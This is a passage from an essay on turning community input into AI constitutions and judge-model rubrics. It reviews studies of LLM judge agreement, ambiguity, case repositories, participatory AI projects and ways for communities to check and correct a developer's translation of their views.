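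*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates this step from the others by dividing methods that infer principles from people's choices into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle to a pair of responses and votes for A, for B or for "not applicable". An executor turns the principles or the votes into one decision. When a community writes its own constitution, its members take the discoverer's role, but a developer still needs an annotator and an executor.

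Suppose the carer's group has three principles: answer directly, be warm, and put safety first. Response A is more direct and warmer, and response B is slightly safer. An executor that gives each principle one vote picks A by two to one, while one that ranks safety above everything picks B. A model that receives all three principles in a prompt might pick either, and the constitution doesn't show how the model ranks them.

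Clifford and colleagues compared a prompted model with a simple majority vote, using the same principles on three datasets of human preferences. The two methods picked the same response 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The prompted model matched people's choices slightly more often than the vote did (64.5 per cent against 60.7 per cent). The researchers suggest that a prompted model can fill gaps in the principles with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy may not come from the principles.

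They also compared six models as annotators. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same response 72 per cent of the time. A model that annotated the same pairs twice voted the same way both times in about 81 per cent of cases, so much of the disagreement comes from each model's own inconsistency and the rest from differences between models. Weaker models account for some of those differences. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the average model agreed with itself, while the small GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the others only 65 to 67 per cent of the time.

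The researchers refined the principles by discarding those that rarely applied or predicted choices badly, and by having a model rewrite borderline ones using examples of where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two executors then rose from 73 to 78 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. Agreement between different annotators rose only from 72 to 73 per cent.

These principles came from a model, and many concerned formatting or detail, so the percentages may not hold for a community's rules. But the three roles exist in any such project, and a developer who claims to have trained a model on a community's principles has identified only the discoverer. In Constitutional AI, the executor is the random draw, which gives every principle roughly equal weight over a training run, though nobody in the 2023 consultation voted for equal weights. For others to check the claim,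 the developer would have to say which model judged the responses, what instructions it had and how the principles were combined.

### Do stronger models agree?

The judges in He and colleagues' study were modest open models, and a more capable judge might make fewer mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three of that year's leading models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether various responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70 per cent of the time, and their agreement score, which allows for chance, was only 0.42. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the Spec's principles and wording. This supports OpenAI's caution that its Model Spec Ranker might have given different results with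 another model.

The cases were deliberately hard, because each set two values against each other. In one, a user who was about to address the board wanted a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing would definitely halve costs. Ordinary requests would presumably divide the judges less. *SpecEval* (2025) found that different judges gave the same model similar average scores for following a specification, but judges with the same average can still disagree about individual responses. If two judges each reject 20 per cent of responses, they could disagree about up to 40 per cent.

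The best evidence that detail helps comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wrote a long specification for each kind of content that a moderation system should flag. The harassment specification has more than 300 lines, including required elements, a decision procedure, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. Given only a paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 24 of every 1,000 conversations about whether the user intended harassment. Given the full specification, they disagreed in one of every 1,000. The largest improvement, for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, was 57-fold.

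Most of those conversations were innocent, which makes agreement easy. The specification also excluded many cases, such as hostility towards the AI and fiction with no real target, so the judges were partly agreeing on a narrower definition. On a harder test, a benchmark of harmful requests, three leading models disagreed about non-violent crime in 84 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 301 for three human annotators who had the same document. On harassment, the difference was small, at 38 for the models and 43 for the annotators.

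Berlin and Swanda also examined a sample of the leading models' remaining disagreements. In most, each model cited a different provision of the same document, and a human could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The specification already set a level of caution for judges, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted those words differently too.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken these models and may well agree more often. But agreement between judges is weak evidence that they have understood the participants. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. Everyone agreed where the regulations specified how to grade. Where the regulations didn't cover how to assess the reasoning, two examiners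 interpreted the rubric one way and the third interpreted it in a different but equally coherent way. The models overwhelmingly graded like the first two, and no model of any size, price or maker graded like the third.

That study is small and has a single dissenting examiner, but it suggests that a developer who picks the model judge that agrees best with a panel of participants may be picking the one that best reproduces the majority's reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses its title phrase to describe a similar danger in courts, where a judge might ask a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a disputed word. The answer looks like a fact about language, although it reflects only one of the readings in dispute.

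### Does vagueness win votes?

Under the public constitution of 2023, the judge chooses the response that is "most worthwhile". The carer could vote for that wording because he greatly valued a direct answer at three in the morning, while someone who distrusts chatbots could vote for it because they think a referral is worth more. They agree on the wording but not on which response it favours, and the judge has to choose between the two responses without hearing from either of them.

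As He and colleagues explain, an ambiguous statute can be easier to pass because each legislator can assume it has the meaning they prefer. Polis may select for vagueness in the same way, since it rewards agreement across groups.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this idea and did not find the expected pattern. Their measure asks a varied set of raters whether a policy permits each of several cases, and separately whether it prohibits it. Asking both ways identifies cases that the policy does not clearly address. If x is the raters' average judgment that the policy permits a case, from 0 to 1, the disagreement about that case is

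d = 4x(1 − x)

A policy's ambiguity is the average of d over all cases. If three of five raters say clearly that a policy permits something and two say clearly that it doesn't, x is 0.6 and d is 0.96, close to the entropy of 0.971 for the same split.

The researchers applied the measure to four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. More ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across both opinion groups in any of them. In a British experiment, an AI system drafted statements for small groups with opposing views. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous drafts, and more agreed slightly or were neutral, but the share who disagreed hardly changed.

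These results are evidence against the suspicion but don't rule it out. The raters were language models, and their scores had only a moderate correlation (0.48) with those of real people on the one subject where Dong and colleagues compared them, so noise could have hidden a real relationship. The statements were also about public policy, where a vague proposal may worry people more than "The AI should be kind" does.

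### The case for open wording

A good reply to all this is that rules ought to leave something open, because the people who write them do not know what will happen and have not fully decided what they would want if it did. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called these problems "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim".

Suppose a user asks how much morphine would be too much for a dying parent, and earlier messages suggest that they intend to give that much. A judge that applied the carer's rule literally might favour a direct answer. A vaguer instruction to protect everyone affected would let the judge respond to a danger the carer had no reason to consider. Vague instructions can also work in practice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model guided by little more than the principle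 of doing what is good for humanity detected harmful responses better than a model trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave better control over the behaviour they addressed.

He and colleagues accept that broad standards have legitimate uses, but argue that they are workable in law because the legal system has institutions for correcting misreadings. Courts publish reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and legislatures leave records of what they meant. If a judge model in constitutional AI misreads "worthwhile" in 10,000 comparisons, the result is 10,000 preference labels, with no written opinion that anyone could appeal. Open wording is therefore reasonable when a community can see how the judge model applies it and object, but risky when the community votes once and has no further involvement.

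### Adding decided cases

Common-law courts narrow an open-ended rule by deciding cases under it. Several researchers propose doing the same for AI by storing examples with agreed outcomes alongside the principles. *Case Repositories* (2023), an OpenAI-funded project, presents this as a complement to AI constitutions.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how the team built its first repository. They collected legal questions, such as a request for a legal strategy for a mobile game company, from Reddit and existing case studies. For each question, they wrote several kinds of AI response, from a warning that the question broke the rules to specific advice. Legal experts said which they preferred and what would have changed their minds, such as learning that many of the game's players were children. The team used these answers to identify the "key dimensions" of a case, including the user's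 location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote new cases that varied one dimension at a time, and members of the public judged the responses to them.

A judge could use such a collection by following the method in *Case Law Grounding* (2023), which is to retrieve similar past cases, select those that apply and decide the new case in line with them. Besides its practical use, this method has a political advantage, because people who could never agree on a theory of when a chatbot should defer to doctors may still agree about a single case, such as one man's question at three in the morning. Unlike a vote on a principle, the varied cases also show where people stop agreeing.

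But cases, like principles, need interpretation. A user might ask at midnight whether a dog should be so sleepy on its painkillers. The carer's case is relevant if the important fact was that he was alone and frightened, but less relevant if it was that he was nursing a dying person. A judge needs some principle to tell which similarities matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* therefore recommends combining cases with principles, and asking people to respond both to rules and to examples of the rules in use. When its author described the Reddit project, the team had not yet used the project's cases to train a model. Berlin and Swanda combined rules with worked examples in their specifications, but did not test how much of the improvement came from the examples.

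The choice of examples can also change the results in ways nobody intended. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models had to say which requirements in the EU's AI Act and in rules for American brokers an automatic checker could verify. Adding a decision procedure, boundary rules and eight worked examples to the instructions reduced the share of contested items by 31 percentage points for the AI Act and 20 for the broker rules. The researchers then replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct. Of the items settled with at least one of the two sets, about a third were settled with only one. Accuracy was 58 per cent with the original examples and 76 per cent with the new ones, barely above the 75 per cent a judge would have scored by answering "yes" to everything.

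A community that adds cases therefore has to choose them as carefully as it words its rules, and focus on the points where judges differ. The carer's group could agree in a few minutes that a patient who is expected to die within weeks is not in "immediate danger", and that one whose breathing suddenly fails is. Neither case would help a judge decide what to do about a patient whose breathing is failing just as the hospice nurse said it would.

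## Who decides what the input meant?

Checking a rule against a transcript can show whether someone understood the participants, but not whether they had any control over the result. The developer of the health chatbot might write down the carer's rule exactly as the carer meant it, including the exception, and then drop it because a manager prefers referrals. Giving the carer's group a veto over the final text wouldn't guarantee an accurate rule either. Late in a long evening, the group might accept "be considerate to carers" because everyone wants to go home, even though that wording leaves out nearly everything the carer said.

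Accuracy and authority are separate in real projects too. Outside experts checked the STELA rules against what participants had said, but participants had no vote on the rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on the statements but not on how they were reworded.

### Six decisions

Authority over a translation is spread across several decisions, and different people can hold each one.

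| Decision | Who usually makes it | A project where participants had more say |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts or examples people react to | The developer, as in OpenAI's consultation | Feminicide news: participants brought local articles |
| Which contributions to remove | The organisers | AdiBhashaa: other native speakers checked the translations |
| What a remark means | Researchers, or a language model they prompt | CALMA: participants coded the material themselves |
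| Cut-offs and weights | Researchers | Pittsburgh food donations: participants proposed each group's share of the votes |
| What is feasible | Moderators, engineers or invited experts | No clear example |
| Final approval | The developer's staff | Community Models: members' votes selected the rules for their chatbot |

A vote at the end gives people less say if a moderator has already removed the statement they would have voted for. Whoever gives final approval can also undo every earlier decision.

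The organisers also decide who makes these decisions. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, found that organisers have "unparalleled authority" over how others take part, including who counts as a stakeholder, what each person's role is and whether the group has to agree.

### Mostly consulted

For the fuller 2023 version of that study, Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They placed the projects on a four-step scale. Organisers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing existing options, collaborate with them on new designs, or let them own the process, which means deciding both the outcome and how to reach it. In most projects, organisers only consulted people.

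Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but only eight projects gave them any input on the model itself, such as which features it used or where to set a classifier's decision boundary. Project leads chose most of the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 that collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys and role play, 57 did so only once. No project let participants rule out AI, but the researchers searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a community that turned AI down would probably not have produced one.

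Often the people consulted were standing in for those the system would affect. Teachers played the part of children to help design a robot, actors played patients for a health counselling bot, and one interviewee consulted colleagues at a technology company who had the relevant background. A teacher may well know what confuses a class, but may also want a quieter robot than the children do.

On other projects, user-experience staff met the participants and then spoke for them to the engineers. One interviewee on the technical side said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". An engineer in that position can't ask the carer what "fobbing off" covers and has to rely on a colleague's account of what the carer said.

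Some projects use a model to stand in for each participant, as the Pittsburgh food charity did. One interviewee found that many participants' priorities had changed greatly by the end of the process, partly because the questions made them think about other people's needs. Such a model, like the simulated jurors in Jury Learning, keeps voting the same way after the person changes their mind.

### Has this changed since 2023?

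Newer surveys don't show a clear change. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and classed 39 as led by communities and only six as public consultations. People helped to formulate the problem in 85 of the 131, whereas Delgado and colleagues had found only eight projects in 80 that aimed to let participants shape the system's purpose. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed how participants could influence decisions, a rule that would exclude much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. The catalogue is better evidence of where participants have influence when they have any. They seldom had it over the model, taking part in model training in 16 projects and in model development in nine.

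Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects and found that researchers usually started the recruitment. They also interviewed five AI researchers from their own networks, too small and selective a sample to show how common the interviewees' experiences are. Two had worked in teams where the technical staff had little to do with the community, much as Delgado and colleagues had found. Three said that partner organisations no longer used the tools they had built, because the researchers had left or the organisation had changed how it collected data.

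*The urban right to AI* (2026) still says that participation in AI often amounts to consultation, with experts defining the problem, choosing the measures of success and controlling updates. But it cites work from 2022 and 2023 for this, so it adds little evidence about the years since.

### Why critics want more than better consultation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement covers for exploitation or for decisions that people had no real part in. Their premise is that machine learning already depends on unpaid and often unwitting work, such as labelling photographs to prove to a website that you are human. They add that companies profit by taking a product into new settings at little extra cost, whereas participation has to start again in each setting. A company therefore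 has reason to consult people once, early on, and use the result where it consulted nobody.

The argument is strongest against one-off exercises. Sloane and colleagues accept that short consultations can be worthwhile if they are designed for a particular setting, and they think people whose activity improves a system should consent to it and be paid. They distinguish both work and consultation from participation as justice, which they describe as a long partnership for mutual benefit and doubt companies can manage. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where participation often takes the form of annotation. Someone paid to compare 500 pairs of answers has done a job, and has no more say over the model if that job is called participation.

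Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful about participation but set limits on what it can do. Unlike citizens with their lawmakers, people invited to a company's workshop have no right to hold the company to account. Birhane and colleagues conclude that private consultations cannot replace democratic politics. On this view, neither Anthropic's moderators nor a thousand survey participants were the right people to settle whether an AI should report crimes to the police.

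They also worry that outsiders will take over what a community has made, and two of their cases show why it matters who controls the data. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people working on machine translation for African languages, votes on its meeting agendas and gives members ways to object to or veto proposals. Its members have far more power inside the project than participants have in most consultations. But because they share their data openly, a company could use it to build products that do little for the people who speak the languages.

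In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, then refused to give companies the recordings. They insisted that any technology built from the data should be made by Māori people and benefit them first. They could enforce this because they held the recordings, which developers wanted. Participants in a consultation usually hand over their contribution at the start, so they lose that bargaining power.

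*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng et al., 2024) argues that general-purpose models impose a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much any community can shape them. One premise is that the companies that own these models have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders and partnerships with advocacy groups expose them to criticism. The other is that people contribute most when they can talk about a setting they know, while a general-purpose model has to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but much less about whether respect matters more than clear intentions for a general-purpose model.

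The rule about parole officers in Community Models was more specific than anything in the public constitution, which fits the second premise. But that premise is about the usual scope of consultations, and a developer could also ask a particular community about a particular use of a general model. The first premise would then matter more, because the developer could still ignore the answer.

Suresh and colleagues propose moving many decisions to a layer between the general model and the finished product. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patient organisations could pool recordings of different dialects, adapt a shared model and test it for known risks. Each clinic and its patients would then decide together whether to use it. Their examples are hypothetical, and the organisations would still depend on whoever owned the general model.

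*Participatory AI* (2025) goes further and says that people affected by a technology should control it. Workers would own the AI tools they use, and governments would regulate AI systems like public utilities. It concedes that companies may need to own some data to recover what they spend on hardware and on producing the data.

### The translator's position

In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, the historian of science Donna Haraway challenged the idea that an impartial expert should interpret what people say. She argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position, and that people who claim to have no position are hiding theirs. For her, objectivity requires people to state their position so that others can hold them to account for what they miss. She did not conclude that every account is equally good, or that oppressed people are always right.

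A translator can miss distinctions by not knowing what to ask. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a large food dataset that lists a single dish called "pottage" for eight African countries, although each has its own version with different ingredients. The people who chose the categories didn't know there was a distinction to record. When Hall and colleagues built their own dataset, World Wide Dishes, contributors told them to ask about utensils and the time of day people eat a dish, which the organisers would not have thought of.

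Sasha Costanza-Chock opens the 2020 book *Design Justice* with an airport body scanner. The operator presses a button for male or female, and the machine flags any part of the body that differs from its standard for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, gets flagged whichever button the operator presses. The designers probably never noticed this because the scanner worked for people like them. People who design a rubric or label scheme can miss problems in the same way, which is the argument for having affected people lead the work and not just comment on it.

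A group member's position is a reason to expect them to notice certain mistakes, but it doesn't give them a mandate to speak for the whole group.

### One document, several readings

Sociologists use the word "translation" more broadly. In a 1986 study, Michel Callon described three researchers who wanted to restock the scallops in a bay in Brittany. They persuaded the fishermen that future catches depended on the answer to the researchers' own question, whether scallop larvae would attach themselves to collectors in the water. A few representatives agreed on behalf of all the fishermen to leave the experimental area alone. One Christmas Eve, other fishermen went in and caught the scallops. For Callon, to translate is to define what other people want and then speak in their name. A translation lasts only as long as those people go along with it.

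A public consultation has the same weak point. The organisers define the problem as one that a consultation can solve, and a few people speak for many. The fishermen could show their disagreement by taking the scallops, but people who dislike a model's constitution may never learn that anyone spoke for them.

In their 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer examined how groups can cooperate without agreeing. They introduced the term "boundary objects" for things that several groups can use for their own purposes while recognising them as the same thing. An animal specimen could mean income to a trapper, a record of vanishing wildlife to an amateur collector and ecological data to a biologist. The three didn't need to agree on why it mattered, as long as the trapper recorded where and when he had caught it.

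The carer's rule could work the same way. Carers could read it as a promise that the chatbot won't fob them off, the company's lawyers as an assurance that emergency advice comes first, and its engineers as text for a judge's prompt. All three groups could approve it in good faith.

The trapper and the biologist could each go on using specimens in their own way, but the model learns from only one reading of the rule. Whoever chooses the judge and writes its instructions decides what the others left open, probably without realising there was a decision to make. An ambiguous document can therefore be a sensible way to get people to work together but still do a poor job of sharing power over a model.

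### Someone has to translate

Developers can fairly reply that somebody has to turn conversations into training material. That still leaves open who should do it, and whether participants can reject the result and have it redone.

World Wide Dishes relied on "community ambassadors", who recruited contributors in their home regions and helped them take part. Most contributions arrived during a month-long campaign in April 2024, and the finished dataset covered 765 dishes from 106 countries. Posts on social media brought in few contributors, so ambassadors approached people they knew. One ambassador had run free AI classes in Lagos for more than six years, and thought this had reassured people that nobody was taking advantage of them.

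The ambassadors helped the organisers and contributors understand each other. They told the organisers that the website had to work on phones with slow 2G connections, and that contributors could read the university's consent form in their own language but not understand it. The team wrote a shorter form and explained terms such as "cookies". The ambassadors also noticed that contributors were uploading photographs from the internet without a suitable licence, so they and the organisers held regular sessions to explain the rules.

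Unlike the user-experience staff in Delgado and colleagues' study, the ambassadors belonged to the communities concerned and could get the project changed. All the core organisers were also ambassadors for their home regions. The organisers still led the data cleaning, consulting other ambassadors when needed, and removed images whose licences they couldn't verify.

The evidence comes from nine organisers, most of them machine learning researchers, reflecting on their own work. Their reflections describe the labour of mediation well, but they can't show whether contributors felt they had any power. Contributors were unpaid, and some ambassadors hesitated to ask friends and relatives to work for free. An ambassador's reputation makes people willing to take part, so the ambassador has the most to lose locally if the project lets those people down.

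### Time and technical knowledge

Participants don't need to make every decision. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean someone "literally coming to the office with me" and having no life of their own, a view they rightly call a straw man. The carer could define "fobbing off" and check the weight on referrals without attending any engineering meetings.

Technical knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Another interviewee said that people who don't know AI can't discuss design choices until someone explains what each choice would do. That is a reason to explain the choices rather than take them away. Participants in Pittsburgh decided how much each group's votes should count without understanding the learning algorithm. Learning enough to take part is still work, as Birhane and colleagues point out, and some people will reasonably prefer to leave the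 choices to someone they trust.

Experts have the best claim to decide what is feasible, and a recent series of workshops shows both the value of their advice and the trouble with it. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops with eight and six members of the public, including priests, students and retirees. Participants made 14 models of imagined AI agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh, and told stories about how the agents might help or harm a community.

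The researchers then took the models to a third workshop, with 43 people from government, industry, AI research and charities. Each group received two or three models and a workbook based on the earlier sessions. The groups placed each agent on a timeline from 2025 to 2035, judged whether it would work, and suggested improvements and the resources it would need.

The timeline was a good idea because it let experts say "not yet" to a proposal, whereas the moderators of Collective Constitutional AI had discarded some proposals entirely. But the people who had made the models were not there, so if an expert proposed dropping a feature to make an agent practical, nobody could say whether that feature had been the whole point. Suggesting an improvement also requires a view about what the agent is for, which technical expertise doesn't provide.

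Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that the makers might have benefited from the discussion, and suggest involving the same people throughout. They also admit that their background in computer science meant they were not neutral when they introduced AI to the public groups. They don't report which agents the experts thought feasible, so their paper is more useful for organising such a check than for judging its effect on people's ideas.

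### Answering for safety and the law

The strongest reason for a developer to keep final approval is that it will have to answer for the harm its model does, so it can't promise to adopt whatever a workshop decides. OpenAI used its final approval to set aside tailored political messages. The law may also limit who can decide. An interviewee who worked on child welfare told Delgado and colleagues that children had a stake in the system but no legal power to make decisions about it.

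However, this reason covers fewer decisions than companies usually keep for themselves. It justifies refusing a rule that would be dangerous or illegal, but not choosing a cut-off to match the length of an existing document, or merging three statements into one. It is also weaker for a company that denies responsibility when others use its model, because that company can't consistently claim the last word on the grounds that it will bear the blame. Suresh and colleagues note that large technology firms have often stressed that they are not liable for such uses.

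The company's responsibility for safety would entitle it to insist that the health chatbot give emergency advice first when a patient's breathing is failing, as the carer himself had asked. The company would still have no right to decide on that basis how many points an answer should lose for dismissing his concerns.

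## How can a community check and correct the translation?

If someone showed the carer a bad paraphrase of his remark, he could quickly spot the mistake, but he couldn't tell from a rule's wording whether the finished chatbot follows it. If it didn't, he might have no way to make the company fix it. A community therefore needs several checks at different points between the workshop and the working model.

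### Returning the draft to participants

In qualitative research, "member checking" means taking a transcript, summary or finding back to the people it came from. It is the earliest and cheapest check, and OpenAI left it out when it drafted changes to its Model Spec. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from outside AI.

For *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) emailed transcripts to 51 people they had interviewed about cancer screening policy in Canada. Only 22 replied, and 16 of those made changes. They reworded 204 passages, corrected 39 transcription errors, added 43 statements and deleted 39. Two people added substantial new insights, and two deleted particularly important or controversial remarks. The researchers lost useful material through the deletions, but the interviewees gained control over what they had said. Some found the transcripts too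 long to read carefully, even though they were officials, experts and advocates. Checking a transcript also can't catch a bad rule, because the rule is written afterwards. The carer could confirm every word of his transcript, and "don't fob people off" could still be turned into "be considerate".

In *Member checking*, Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) report on interviews with 63 people with melanoma about what led them to see a doctor. They posted a four-page summary of their findings, with quotations and space for comments, to the 50 who were well enough and whose addresses were known. Of these, 28 sent it back, and nearly all agreed with it. Their agreement is weak evidence that the findings were accurate, partly because of how the summary was worded. Patients were asked whether people "sometimes seem to think" a skin change is not serious enough for a doctor, and a patient could agree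 without ever having thought so. Birt and colleagues also discuss the worry that patients accept a researcher's account much as they accept a doctor's decision.

*Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* also points out that participants are often poorly placed to judge findings that researchers have anonymised, combined and stripped of context. A list of general principles for a chatbot fits that description. In a 2017 literature review, Thomas found little evidence that member checks had improved research findings, though he considered them useful for getting approval for quotations and in collaborative projects. Some checks also involve very few people. In *REConnect*, Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) drew principles from 26 community software projects and checked them with four representatives of partner organisations.

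People seem to disagree with findings more readily when they can rearrange them. In *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) held 18 sessions with 88 people around a national park in Vietnam about the pressures that might lead residents to break conservation law. Villagers saw pictures of these pressures, ranked by how often they had come up in earlier fieldwork, then reordered them and added new examples. The researchers concluded that the presence of authorities had probably inhibited people in the earlier interviews. However, 52 of the 88 had not taken part before, so the sessions tested whether the findings fitted the community more than whether the researchers had understood particular speakers. The researchers also made the final decision about what the new rankings meant.

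The carer's group could do something similar with draft rules. Each card would show a rule, two responses and a note of which one follows the rule better. Asking the group "What would this rule get wrong?" is better than asking "Do you agree?"

### Testing a definition before anyone builds on it

Participants can also check a definition before it becomes a rubric or classifier. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) had participants check a definition of "erasure", a type of harmful speech that denies or flattens differences between social groups in ways that take power from some of them. An earlier research team had written the definition and listed 12 patterns of erasure, such as denying that a group exists or minimising its suffering.

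Nguyen and colleagues recruited 23 New Yorkers for six two-hour workshops and paid them $75 each. Participants first gave examples from their own lives and proposed their own definitions of erasure. They then sorted sample statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful, and saw the existing definition only afterwards. The order mattered because people tended to say the definition looked reasonable once they saw it. They also endorsed several patterns that nobody had raised beforehand, including calls to exclude a group. Their earlier, unprompted examples are better evidence of what they meant by "erasure".

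The sorting exercise clarified the boundary between exclusion and erasure, which the definition had left unclear. Participants thought that limiting an event to women was exclusion but not erasure. They called it erasure when the announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces, because that implied trans women are not women. A classifier that flagged every exclusion as erasure would mislabel the first kind of announcement.

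Participants also found gaps. One described mahjong being repackaged for white buyers as an original creation, and the researchers proposed adding failure to credit a culture's contributions to the list. Another gap is harder to fix. A single love story about a man and a woman is not a problem, but one participant said it would be erasure if the model still assumed a couple was a man and a woman after 100 prompts. A rubric or reward model that scores one output at a time cannot detect this, however well it defines erasure.

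The researchers decided which suggestions became proposed refinements. Some participants said that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by letting others dismiss them without listening. Nguyen and colleagues left this as an open question because the labels describe political positions rather than marginalised groups. The reason is defensible, but participants had no vote on the question, and they leaned liberal, so a more conservative group might have pressed it harder. The study also ended before anyone built an instrument from the refined definition, so nobody yet knows whether these corrections improve measurement.

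### A record from remark to rule

Participants can only contest a decision like that if they know about it. A developer could keep a record that links every rule, label or criterion to the remarks behind it and gives a reason for whatever was left out. For the carer's workshop, with a second participant's request added, part of an invented record might look like this:

| Remark | What became of it | Reason | When to look again |
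|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't ever fob people off like that" | Rule 4: answer before suggesting professional help | Six other people said something similar | If users report unsafe answers |
| "Unless her breathing's going" | Exception to rule 4, widened to any immediate danger | The drafter wanted to cover other emergencies | If judges disagree about "immediate" |
| "I'd had professionals all day" | Left out | The chatbot rarely knows what help a user has had | If the chatbot starts to remember earlier conversations |
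| "It should ring the night nurse for me" | Left out | The chatbot cannot make calls | If the company adds calling |

The carer could see from the second row that someone had widened his exception, and could object. Once models could use other software, the last column could have prompted a review of Collective Constitutional AI's statement about reporting illegal activity.

Legislatures keep a similar record. When a statute is unclear, American judges sometimes consult committee reports and debates to work out what its authors meant. Critics object that legislators voted for the text, not the reports, and that a long enough record contains support for almost any reading. A developer with a thousand statements could likewise find a remark to justify nearly any rule. The record is more trustworthy if the drafters write it while they draft the rules and include remarks that count against them.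 It still cannot show that a drafter understood a remark correctly or that the model follows the rule.

Most dataset documentation serves the people who will use the data. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) spent two and a half years with workers at data-labelling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, they argued for documenting how data is produced, in a form designed around the workers' needs. A community's record likewise needs to serve the people who contributed to it. A spreadsheet of rule numbers may be enough for an auditor, but the carer needs to be able to search for his own words and reply. He may also need a pseudonym, because a detailed story about his mother's death could identify him.

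### How much did the translators' choices matter?

A complete record can list dozens of choices without showing which ones affected the result. Multiverse analysis, a statistical method, tests which ones did by running every reasonable combination of choices and comparing the results. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with a public consultation, using the example of a hypothetical system that predicts which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance.

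The researchers picked four decisions about building the model. Developers could train on any combination of nine racial and ethnic groups (511 possibilities), leave out race, sex, both or neither, process income in four ways, and use a simple or a complex model. That makes 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 models. Four more decisions, about how to test a model's fairness, gave 48 ways of evaluating each one. They trained every model and calculated all 784,896 scores.

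One of the two fairness measures was the largest gap in sensitivity between any two groups:

gap = max |sensitivity of group i − sensitivity of group j|

Sensitivity is the share of people with insurance whom the model correctly identifies. A gap of 0 means the model does equally well for every group, and a gap of 1 is the worst possible. Across the full set, gaps ranged from 0 to 1, and much of the variation came from the evaluation method rather than the models.

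For example, suppose a model identifies 80 per cent of insured people in the majority group, 50 per cent of the 100 insured people in one minority, and 90 per cent of the 300 in another. The largest gap between groups is 40 percentage points. If the evaluator pools the two minorities, the model has identified 320 of 400 people, or 80 per cent, which equals the majority's rate, so the measured gap is zero.

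The researchers asked visitors to a music website which options they would choose, and 517 people answered at least one question. The evaluation method respondents chose most often kept every group separate and used data from the whole population, which is stricter than the methods in much published research. The most popular model was close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Participants split almost evenly on whether to measure fairness by sensitivity or by precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct.

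However, the popular answers were not always good ones. About half of the participants wanted to train on data from all groups, but the second most popular choice was to use only data from white people. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introductory text may have influenced this result. They did not check in detail whether participants understood the questions, and the participants were not the people such a system would affect. The full range of scores also overstates the uncertainty a careful team would face, because 510 of the 511 combinations of groups exclude at least one group.

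The same method could test the translation of a public consultation. A team might try three cut-offs for consensus, merge similar statements or keep them separate, use two templates for the principles, and switch between three model judges. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions. The team could compare them without training 36 chatbots by having each version choose the better response in each of the same 500 pairs. If all 36 agreed on 430 pairs, participants could spend their time on the 70 where the versions differed.

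This would find choices that looked technical but changed the outcome, though it would miss any mistake that all 36 versions share. For example, if a moderator had already deleted the carer's remark, every version would lack it, and the versions might still agree perfectly.

### Judging the trained model on new cases

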